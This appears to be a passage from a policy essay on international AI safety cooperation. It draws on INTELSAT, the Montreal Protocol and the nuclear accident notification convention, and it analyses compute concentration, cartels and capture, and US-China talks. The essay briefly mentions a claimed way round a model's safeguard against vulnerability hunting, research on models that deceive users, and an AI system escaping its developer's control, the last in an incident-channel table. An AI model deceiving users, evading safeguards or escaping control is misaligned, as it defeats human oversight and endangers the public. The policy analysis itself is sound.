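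Each operator had one vote for every percentage point of the costs it bore. Comsat started with 61.0 votes, although some later accounts say 60.1. Britain had 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75 and Australia 2.75, and thirteen smaller members held the rest. Ordinary matters needed a simple majority of the votes cast, so Comsat could decide them alone. For fourteen kinds of important decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5. If the committee had not agreed after sixty days, this margin fell to 8.5 for some of them, including the choice of satellite for global coverage.

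When Comsat held 61.0 of the 100 votes, an important decision needed 73.5. The other members had only 39.0 between them, so they could not pass one without Comsat. Comsat needed another 12.5 votes, and the table shows who could provide them at the original shares.

| Partners voting with Comsat | Votes they add | Enough for 12.5? | Enough for 8.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8.4 | No | No |
| Britain and Canada | 12.15 | No | Yes |
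| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| Britain and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |

No single partner had enough votes to help Comsat carry a decision. Britain fell 0.1 votes short of even the lower margin, so close that the drafters may well have intended it. Blocking Comsat was much harder, because partners with more than 26.5 votes between them had to refuse. The four largest held only 24.35, so it took at least five partners. This assumes that every member's votes counted, though members with less than 1.5% had to join with others to get a seat on the committee.

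The agreement also capped the combined share of all later members at 17%. The original members' shares shrank proportionally to make room for newcomers, but even if the newcomers took the full 17%, Comsat would keep about 50.6% and could still decide ordinary matters alone.

### What the members shared and what they kept back

The members jointly owned the satellites and the equipment for controlling them, but each country arranged its own ground stations for sending and receiving signals. The committee had to approve a station before it could use the satellites. The members did share knowledge of how to build and run ground stations, which American and British engineers taught to other countries in seminars.

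Under INTELSAT's standard contract terms, members could use inventions from the joint work without paying royalties, but only for the joint system, so a company could not use them free of charge in a competing satellite. The agreement almost completely excluded launch technology. Members did not share the cost of developing rockets, apart from adapting them for the satellites, and the rule on sharing inventions and technical data excluded anything about launchers. America's launchers had grown out of its missile programmes, and a country that knew how to put a satellite into orbit had learned much of what it needed for a long-range missile. Withholding the technology did not stop European states, led by France, from later developing their own launcher.

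So the partners shared a commercial product and withheld a military one. They could share the commercial product because an international telephone call has to be connected at both ends. Comsat could not sell a call from New York to Paris unless the French were willing to connect it. Most members were each other's customers and suppliers, and none of them lost sales when another got better at using the satellites.

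The United States also had a large lead and used it to get favourable terms, but those terms did not last. The permanent agreement, printed in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), dates from 1971 and came into force in 1973. It tied each member's investment to its use of the system. It also capped any one member's votes on the board at 40% and divided any excess equally among the others. Statements that Comsat's share fell to 40% refer to this cap on votes, which applied however much Comsat invested.

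The new voting rule took away Comsat's absolute veto. The board could make an important decision with the support of either at least four members who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the members, regardless of their share of the votes. With 40% of the votes, Comsat could still block a decision under the first rule, but it needed three other members to block one under the second. Comsat also gave up its role as permanent manager and stayed on under a contract that ended six years after the agreement came into force.

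The members also protected their joint business. Anyone planning a separate international satellite system had to consult the others first, to avoid "significant economic harm" to INTELSAT. This protection was fairly weak, because the assembly of governments could respond only with a recommendation. Private satellite operators eventually competed with INTELSAT, which became a private company in 2001. Governments kept a small organisation to oversee its public service commitments.

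### A tendency with two conditions

The pattern does not always hold. Fusion in 1958 was decades from the market, but the joint laboratory failed. INTELSAT had a product to sell almost immediately, yet it lasted 37 years as an intergovernmental organisation. Of these cases, only ITER fits well, because its members share a research machine while they prepare to compete over what comes next.

Comparing gains and losses is a better guide than the three stages. In 1958 Britain could afford its own fusion experiments, so it would have saved little by sharing, and it thought it had a lot to lose. INTELSAT's members would have spent far more on separate systems and had little to fear from each other. A designer can therefore ask whether the partners would be competing for the same buyers, and whether one of them could afford to do the work alone. The number of years until the first sale is a rough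 and sometimes misleading guide to whether they would compete.

Explaining both cases this way is risky because anyone can find gains and losses to fit a known outcome. Both cases also involved other motives, since Britain had opposed Euratom for reasons unconnected with fusion and the United States supported INTELSAT partly to win influence during the Cold War. Two or three cases are enough to refute a law but too few to establish a better one. The two questions are most useful if the designer answers them before the negotiations begin, because the outcome can then prove the answers wrong.

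### AI: the thing under study is already on sale

AI doesn't pass through the stages in order. Developers began selling chatbots while researchers were still working out how to make them safe. In May 2024, the ministers in Seoul were still planning how to decide when a model's risks would count as severe. Research is expensive, competition for customers is intense, and the basic safety methods are unsettled, all at the same time.

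AI safety researchers study the same models that companies sell. A fusion physicist can run experiments on ITER without using anything a company hopes to sell. Someone who studies how a frontier model deceives its users needs access to that model, from which the developer earns revenue. Researchers can freely download some models and study them without permission, but their findings may not hold for more capable models that developers keep closed.

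It would therefore be hard to persuade the companies to build frontier models in a joint laboratory. Sharing the work would save them a great deal of money, but they compete for the same buyers, and several have shown that they can pay for it alone. Delay is another problem. ITER's members can tolerate a nine-year delay because nobody has a working fusion plant yet, but a shared AI system that arrived nine years late would be useless as a frontier model. A joint laboratory is more plausible among states without a leading developer, because they would save a lot of money and have few sales to lose, though it would not give them any leverage over the leading companies.

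Cooperation on safety has better prospects, particularly where the work reveals little about how to build a model. Rivals can still treat incident definitions or verification methods as pre-competitive, because no developer expects to rely on selling them for income.

### What researchers and developers still share

Data on scientific papers give some idea of how open the field has been. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been the most frequent foreign partner on American AI safety papers since 2017. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their series ends in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The data show that scientists kept working together while relations between their governments got worse, but they don't cover how scientists reacted to the commercial race that followed. A paper with authors from several foreign countries counts once for each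 country, so the countries' percentages overlap.

American companies once shared AI research and technology with China. Microsoft opened a research laboratory there in 1998, and in 2015 a team at the lab introduced deep residual networks, which greatly advanced the field. Bucknall and colleagues point out that joint ventures by American firms also significantly helped Chinese technology companies, including chipmakers. Few people treated AI as strategically sensitive then, but the United States now restricts China's access to advanced chips to protect its lead in AI. Bucknall and colleagues observe that precautions that seem sufficient before a technology becomes sensitive may not seem so later. An arrangement that starts as open research may therefore need a rule for what happens if a government changes its mind about sharing that research.

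Developers have become selective about what they publish. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing both competition and safety. But OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of their 2025 tests on each other's models. These examples are consistent with developers sharing less about capability without sharing less about safety, but they are weak evidence because there are only two and the companies chose what to release. A better test would count each developer's safety and capability papers separately, before and after it began selling models. Some safety methods also improve the product, so the counts would still depend on how researchers classified the papers.

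### When accidents do not cost the seller enough

Being on the market should eventually push AI companies to cooperate on safety, as it did nuclear operators, but this depends on the seller paying for accidents. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can complain, sue or go to a competitor, so the developer has good reason to learn how others prevent it. The developer has less reason to learn how to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers, such as an epidemic that someone started with a model's help, because the victims may be unable to prove what part the model played. A company also can't lose more than it owns. Other people bear any damage beyond that, so neither the company nor its insurer has a financial reason to prevent all of it.

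Commercial pressure is therefore weakest for the accidents that worry governments most. A government can strengthen that pressure by making developers liable for more of the harm they cause to others, by requiring insurance or by ordering them to report incidents. Greater liability can also make a company reluctant to report what went wrong, since a plaintiff might use the report in court. INTELSAT's members dealt with a simpler version of this problem by agreeing not to hold each other liable if a satellite failed. AI developers that exchange incident reports may want similar protection from each other. Extending that protection to claims by the public would remove one of their reasons to cooperate.

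A leading AI state could also follow INTELSAT's example by giving other countries a share in testing and some votes on how it is done, while keeping the model weights to itself, as the United States kept its rocket technology. Sharing the work while protecting the technology would be harder with AI, because some tests reveal how to get more out of a model, whereas running a ground station didn't teach anyone how to build a missile. The United States also had something to offer in 1964 that its partners couldn't easily get elsewhere, whereas many countries can now buy access to a capable model from a company, or download one for free, without joining an international body. They would probably want something more in return for accepting common rules, such as early warning of dangerous capabilities or a say in when a model is released.

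## Third decision: what follows from AI being held by a few firms

Countries that want something in return for accepting common rules will have to get it from a few companies, most of them American, or from the governments that control those companies. A few firms can reach and monitor some agreements more easily than many could, because they can all negotiate together and each will notice if another breaks its word. But they could also agree on things that harm everyone else. Whether the benefit or the risk matters more depends on how concentrated the industry is and who bears the damage when something goes wrong.

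### How few firms there are

The table below comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much computing power the largest developers were using at the end of 2025. The unit is one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The last column shows each developer's share of the total for the five.

| Developer | Best estimate (millions of H100s) | 90% range | Share of the five |
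|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

All five belong to American companies, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. None of them dominates the group as Comsat dominated INTELSAT, and the ranges are too wide to say for certain whether OpenAI or DeepMind is ahead.

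The list leaves out Chinese firms. Epoch AI says in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) that it started with American developers because it knows that industry better, and that the leading Chinese labs are also globally competitive. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* counts six leading Chinese AI firms, which together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. The number of frontier developers is therefore between five and about eleven, depending on how close to the front a company has to be to count.

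The companies that own the chips are a different group. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any computing power they rent abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use, so a rule on large training runs could bind the developers, the chip owners or both.

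An agreement that bound only the five developers would still leave out most AI chips. If Google's 5 million H100s are a quarter of the world's total, there are about 20 million in all, and the five developers use roughly 30% of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

Investment is even more lopsided. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by The Next Web (2026). Quartz notes the index's caveat that the Chinese figure greatly understates China's spending, because state-backed funds have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000.

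The gap in performance is much smaller than the gap in money or chips. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Several stronger American models have come out since then, and a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in how well models do difficult work. Even so, a list of the biggest spenders would miss some companies whose models are nearly as capable.

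### Why small numbers can help

An agreement among five firms needs ten pairs of companies to trust each other, and one among fifty needs 1,225. With fewer firms, inspectors also have fewer sites to visit, and a firm will find it harder to break a promise without the others finding out. Besides these practical advantages, the economist Mancur Olson gave a deeper reason why small groups cooperate more easily in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

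Olson studied how a group's size affects whether its members pay for a public good, such as a higher price won by a farmers' lobby. In a large group, each member gets too little of the benefit to pay unless compelled or rewarded. In a very small group, one member's share of the benefit may be large enough to cover the whole cost. Olson called such a group "privileged", the term that Blomquist and colleagues apply to very powerful states. In a medium-sized group, no member would pay alone, but everyone can see who has paid. Olson thought these groups might or might not get the good, and would need some organisation to do so.

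Differences in size also affect who contributes. The largest member gets the most from the common good, so it may provide the good by itself, and the smaller members can benefit without contributing. This is more likely if one member is far larger than the rest, but none of the five developers is.

### A worked example

A simple model shows how the number of firms interacts with outside harm. The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

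Suppose a precaution costs a firm 2 and prevents an expected loss (the size of the damage multiplied by its probability) of 5. The industry bears a share *s* of that loss, split equally among its *n* firms, for instance because one company's accident scares customers away from all of them. The rest of the loss falls on people outside the industry. Society gains 3 each time a firm takes the precaution, so ideally every firm would take it.

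A firm that takes the precaution alone pays 2 and gets back only its share of the industry's saving, 5*s*/*n*. It will act without prompting if 5*s*/*n* is more than 2. If all *n* firms agree to take the precaution, each still pays 2 but benefits from *n* precautions, so its return is *n* times 5*s*/*n*, or 5*s*. Each firm gains from the pact if 5*s* is more than 2.

| Industry's share of the loss (*s*) | Firms (*n*) | Return from acting alone | Return to each firm from a full pact | What happens |
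|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | Each firm acts unprompted |
| 1 | 6 | 0.83 | 5 | The firms need a pact |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 2.5 | The firms need a pact |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.42 | 2.5 | The firms need a pact |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | No pact pays |
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.17 | 1 | No pact pays |

When the industry bears the whole loss, two firms behave like Olson's privileged group, but six have to organise. When it bears half, even two firms need a pact. When it bears a fifth, firms will not make a pact, because each would spend 2 to get back 1. With these numbers, a pact is worthwhile only if the industry bears more than two-fifths of the loss. Below that share, reducing the number of firms does not help, because even a monopolist would lose money on the precaution. Only an outside authority can then secure it, either by ordering firms to take it or by making them pay for more of the damage.

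So concentration helps with losses the firms share, such as a bug that drives customers away from AI agents in general, but does very little about harm to outsiders. Estimating *s* is probably more useful to a designer than counting firms, although nobody can estimate it precisely for an accident that has never happened.

A pact can fail even when it benefits its members. With six firms and *s* at 0.5, a firm that secretly drops the precaution saves 2 and loses only 0.42. Every member has this incentive, so the pact needs a way to detect and penalize cheating. Cheating is easier to detect among six firms than among sixty.

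The model also leaves out rivalry for market share. Suppose the precaution makes a product slower, so that a firm taking it alone loses customers worth another 1. With two firms and *s* at 1, acting alone now costs 3 and returns 2.5, so neither firm acts. A pact still returns 5 for a cost of 2, because customers have no less careful firm to switch to. Competition therefore makes an agreement more valuable to the firms than it is in the basic model. But if customers pay more for a safer product, a firm may take the precaution for profit and not want its competitors to do the same.

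The model also assumes that each firm's precaution prevents the same loss, however many other firms take it. But if an attacker needs only one poorly protected AI system, the first five firms' precautions may prevent almost nothing until the sixth firm joins them. The model further assumes that the firms agree on the numbers, whereas AI developers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is.

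### How a few firms can do harm

A safety pact between a few AI firms can be effective because there are few alternatives to those firms. For the same reason, they could use a pact to act as a cartel, agreeing to delay a cheap model or to set a standard that a new competitor can't afford to meet. This risk is why agreements between competitors can lead to lawsuits even if they mention safety.

Another danger is capture, in which a rule-making or inspecting body comes to serve the firms it is meant to check, even without bribery. Olson's reasoning explains much of this. A lenient rule may be worth billions to each of five companies, while each member of the public loses only a little and has no reason to study the matter. The companies can also organise much more easily than the public can. Officials also learn about the technology from the firms they regulate, and some may hope to work for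 them later.

A strict rule can also be a sign of capture, because large companies may welcome expensive requirements that they can afford and smaller competitors can't. Who a rule keeps out and who supplied the evidence for it are therefore better indicators of capture than how strict it is.

Companies have become the largest group of witnesses on AI in the hearings that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts. Their share rose from 13% to 37%, while the share of academics fell to 15%. This suggests that the industry has influence, but it is only weak evidence of capture, because legislators need to hear from the people who build the systems and may ignore what they are told.

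Governments' dependence on companies for information is easier to document. According to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), companies control most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. Outsiders can also see less than they used to. The United Nations University notes that industry produces over 90% of notable models and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as dataset sizes and training time for several of their largest systems.

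A government can reduce this dependence by employing its own testers, but the companies have much more money. The American government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026, according to Epoch AI. An institute does not need to match that to test a model, but it has to compete with the companies to hire people who know how to do the testing.

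Countries without a frontier developer have even less influence. Wilkinson and colleagues find that many poorer countries put access to AI infrastructure ahead of writing their own rules, and that middle powers have become less keen on strict rules because they worry about being cut off from the technology. Blomquist and colleagues warn that the gap between countries that build frontier AI and countries that use it leaves safety cooperation to a few decision-makers. In the model's terms, these countries bear much of the outside harm but are home to none of the *n* firms. Their absence makes a pact easier to negotiate but also more likely to neglect their interests.

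### CFC producers and the Montreal Protocol

The treaty that saved the ozone layer is a useful test because a few chemical companies made the product and almost everyone else bore the damage. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were the standard gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers disputed the science for years.

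DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It bore only a tiny part of the cost of additional skin cancers, so *s* was close to zero, and the model predicts that neither DuPont alone nor a pact among producers would have stopped production. The producers did not in fact stop. DuPont looked for substitutes in the 1970s but cut back that work around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, and few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal.

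The threat of regulation changed what was profitable. By 1986 scientists had discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and American producers expected their government to impose new limits, which would not have bound their European competitors. That year DuPont and the American industry's lobby group came out in favour of an international limit. Historians disagree about how far DuPont was responding to the science, to fear of rules that applied only at home, or to the prospect of selling substitutes.

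In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It also restricted trade in these CFCs with countries that did not join. DuPont had not asked for cuts this deep, but in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990, governments agreed to phase them out.

The small number of producers helped in two ways. Governments could calculate national consumption from production, imports and exports, without inspecting millions of refrigerators. And once the largest firm expected limits at home, it had a commercial reason to want them everywhere. But concentration also gave producers influence over governments' positions. The European Community first favoured a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its producers little because they had spare capacity.

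The outcome also suited the companies in a way that harmed others. Some of the substitutes they later sold were powerful greenhouse gases, and governments did not agree to phase down the main group of them until 2016. Few negotiators in 1987 were thinking about that, so this was not necessarily capture, but a treaty that relies on producers for an alternative will tend to get the one they want to sell.

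Production later spread to countries where it was harder to monitor. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They relied on air samples from distant monitoring stations, which cannot reveal an unreported AI training run.

AI developers have less reason than DuPont to welcome a limit on their product. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and it could hope to sell a substitute. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their revenue from AI models and have no substitute to offer. The comparison works better for precautions of moderate cost, such as screening out requests for help with pathogens. A developer that already pays for such screening, or expects its own government to require it, may want its foreign competitors held to the same rule. The CFC case suggests that states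 can create that interest by first making a credible threat of domestic regulation.

### Open-weight models and Chinese developers

A few firms can make an agreement work only if people can't easily get what those firms supply elsewhere. In AI they often can, because some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models, change them and remove their safeguards. The developers can't recall the models or see how people use them. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

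How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models. Published estimates from 2024 and 2025 put the lag at about three months to about a year, depending on the method and the date, and it may have changed since. A lag of that size limits what a pact can do but doesn't make it worthless. Suppose five developers agree not to release a model that is very good at finding security flaws until software companies have had time to repair the worst ones. If a comparable open-weight model is six months away, the agreement gives those companies six months. That may be enough to repair many important programs, but much too short to rebuild a country's defences against epidemics.

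The effect differs between tasks. Pacing suffers most, because firms that wait lose customers to firms that don't, and the dangerous ability becomes available anyway. Restrictions on misuse also lose much of their value once someone can do the same thing with a downloaded model. But it is worth companies sharing information about attacks on their own systems and warning each other of incidents, regardless of what other developers release.

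The worked example gives a rough idea of how Chinese developers affect a pact among American ones. If *k* of the *n* firms join, each member pays 2 and gets back *k* times 5*s*/*n*. If the industry bears half the loss (*s* = 0.5) and consists only of the five American developers, each gets back 2.5, so they all gain by joining. With six Chinese firms outside the pact, each member gets back 1.14, because the firms that pay nothing receive more than half of the saving. At least nine of the eleven would then have to join for members to gain. If the industry bore the whole loss (*s* = 1), five members would be just enough, since each would get back 2.27.

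The calculation wrongly treats the eleven firms as equals. If the American companies have much more revenue to lose from an accident that discredits AI, they bear a larger share of the industry's loss, and a pact among them survives more easily. The calculation is still a reason to expect an American pact to be most fragile where it would be most useful to outsiders, because a lower *s* raises the number of members the pact needs.

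Chinese companies could in principle join, but an agreement between Chinese and American firms would depend on what both governments allow. Wilkinson and colleagues think that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to restrict its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. A serious accident could change both positions, and Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare for that situation.

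Chip production is also concentrated, with Taiwan's TSMC making almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. Governments that influence who gets those chips therefore have another way to slow down developers that haven't signed an agreement. Restricting chips does not affect models already available for download, and it relies on the same export restrictions that make talks with China harder.

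### What a government can do to a firm

Some precautions need an outside authority, and in June 2026 the American government showed that it could act on a single company within days. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of the more restricted Mythos 5, with added safeguards against misuse. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. His letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

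Anthropic disabled both models that evening for all customers, including Americans, presumably because it could not quickly tell which of them were foreign nationals. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees, according to the Estonian site am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Older Anthropic models stayed available.

Anthropic said officials believed there was a way around the safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from looking for software vulnerabilities. It replied that this method had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds that Lutnick's letter mentioned possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern. A person close to Anthropic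 told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 with the company and approved it before release.

The government apparently learned of the problem from Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing power and also builds its own AI models. An Amazon researcher found the method, and the company's chief executive passed it on to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). A small industry can therefore help a government find out about a risk, because firms study each other's products closely, but the firm that reports the risk may also benefit from the government's response.

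The legal basis was uncertain. An expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Others pointed out that export rules do not cover remote access, which is how customers use the models. Anthropic complied before any court could settle the question. A company that depends on its government for contracts, chips and permission to sell abroad may comply with a demand that it could have defeated in court.

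On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols and releases for these and future models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) also reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners after talks with the government, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he disliked the idea of officials picking customers. In less than three weeks, the government had obtained a say in one developer's future releases and a delay from another developer without a new law or treaty.

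This kind of leverage is powerful but hard to predict, and a government can use it for purposes other than safety. In March the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to CNA's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, Axios reports*. Reuters described the measure as retaliation for the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The leverage also works only on models that a company runs itself. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on 9 June, an order on 12 June would have come too late to block foreign access.

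Foreign governments had no part in the decision. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI and online safety, noted that the suspension affected British as well as American customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty, according to am.ee. As worded, the order would also have covered British government staff who tested either model. Anthropic could not have promised on its own that those staff would keep their access, so a country that plans to rely on joint testing, or on an American model for its cyber defence, would need the United States to agree in advance that the country's testers keep theirs when such an order is in force.

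## Working through governments

Only another government can negotiate with Washington over whether foreign testers keep their access to American models. Governments can also contribute several other things that firms can't, but most of what they have agreed on AI so far makes little use of them.

### What only states can supply

A state can bind every company on its territory and can also let foreign inspectors in. An industry body can arrange inspections of its members if they agree, but it can't give anyone the right to enter a non-member's data centre.

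States also have intelligence services, which can tell inspectors where to look. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews five security agreements. In two of them, someone else exposed a secret weapons programme before any inspector did. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's nuclear work in 2002, and defectors revealed the Soviet Union's biological weapons. Intelligence services recruit such people and can check their stories against satellite images and intercepted messages.

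Unlike an AI company, an elected government can also claim a mandate from the people who would suffer in an accident. But elections also make its promises less durable, because the next government may disagree with them.

### Summit declarations

A declaration is the easiest commitment for a government to make. At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". Later negotiators could quote this shared wording back to rival governments. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, in which scientists give governments a shared account of the evidence.

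Governments that sign a summit declaration are not obliged to return for the next summit or do what they said. China signed the Bletchley text but not the ministerial statement in Seoul six months later. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the declaration while the United States and Britain refused. The subject of the summits has also drifted, with the Paris meeting called an "AI Action Summit" and the 2026 New Delhi meeting an "AI Impact Summit". A declaration is therefore most useful if it gives a specific job to an organisation that has staff and will outlast the summit.

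### The network of AI safety institutes

In November 2024, the international network of AI safety institutes ran its first joint exercise, on Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. Members tested its general knowledge, its tendency to invent things and its performance in different languages. Because its weights are public, they didn't need the developer's permission. Running the same tests in several countries showed them where their methods gave different results. Even a difference in how two institutes word their instructions can change the same model's scores.

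The exercise could not influence the model's release, which had happened months before. Members would need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model together. An inexpensive improvement would be for each institute's testing agreement with a developer to specify which partner governments may see a dangerous result, and how soon, so that nobody has to negotiate over confidentiality during an emergency.

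An institute's priorities also change with its government. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included guarding American technology against what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation. The center still tests models, so its technical partnerships can continue, but it may now oppose partners that hope to turn shared test results into binding rules.

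### The United States and China, 2024 to 2026

China is outside the network, so it and the United States, the two leading AI powers, have to deal with each other directly. Their officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the meeting ended without a joint statement. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons decisions, but set up no procedure for verifying compliance. The Geneva talks did not continue under President Trump.

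The current dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two teams discussed AI during their economic consultations in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents there and kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The two governments agreed on both the dialogue and the channel during Xi's state visit a few days later. Their accounts differ on what to call the subject. The White House said both sides had agreed on "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, while *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, refers to artificial intelligence throughout.

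According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the United States wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems. The two sides expected to compare testing methods and ways of keeping human judgement in command. He warned his audience to have no illusions about the countries' differences.

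Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company is based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

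Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, which cites Xinhua. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI and would not permit it.

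These positions are less contradictory than they sound, because Xi was asking for coordination between two countries, while Trump was rejecting rules for all countries. After the summit, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). His remarks suggest that a bilateral agreement has better prospects than a global agency while he is president, but they are weak evidence because he said different things to different audiences and neither government has published such regulations.

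The military result is similarly hard to assess. On 20 November Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement. Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. Bessent's version covers more than the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons. But a commander could be "involved" by approving a whole operation or by confirming each strike, and nobody has explained which would satisfy the agreement.

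What happened next is unclear. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed another round of the dialogue for 27 November. In December, the South China Morning Post still described the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. It noted that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who leads for China, did not appear to have met on the subject in Shenzhen.

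Farm trade got further than AI. Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that officials held two days of agricultural talks in Beijing the week after the summit. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought results would be easier to show in farm trade than in AI or chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI talks, because the trade board's farm group took six months to meet after the presidents agreed on the board in May, whereas the AI agreement was little more than two months old in early December.

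### Designing the incident channel

The September agreement left the most important details open. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

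The two governments already belong to the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which settles these questions for nuclear accidents. States adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, which the Soviet Union admitted only after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. The table compares the convention's main rules with an illustrative version for AI.

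| Question | Nuclear accident convention | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Which events count? | Accidents at listed kinds of facilities that may send harmful radiation across a border | An AI system that its developer no longer controls and that may have reached computers abroad |
| Who sends and receives? | A contact point in each country, reachable at all hours | A duty officer, with AI specialists on call |
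| What is in the message? | Time, place, nature and likely cause of the accident, and how the radiation may spread | Which system it is, when it escaped, how to recognise its activity and how to block it |
| What follows? | The sender responds promptly to requests for more information | The receiver acknowledges the message within an hour, and the sender gives regular updates |

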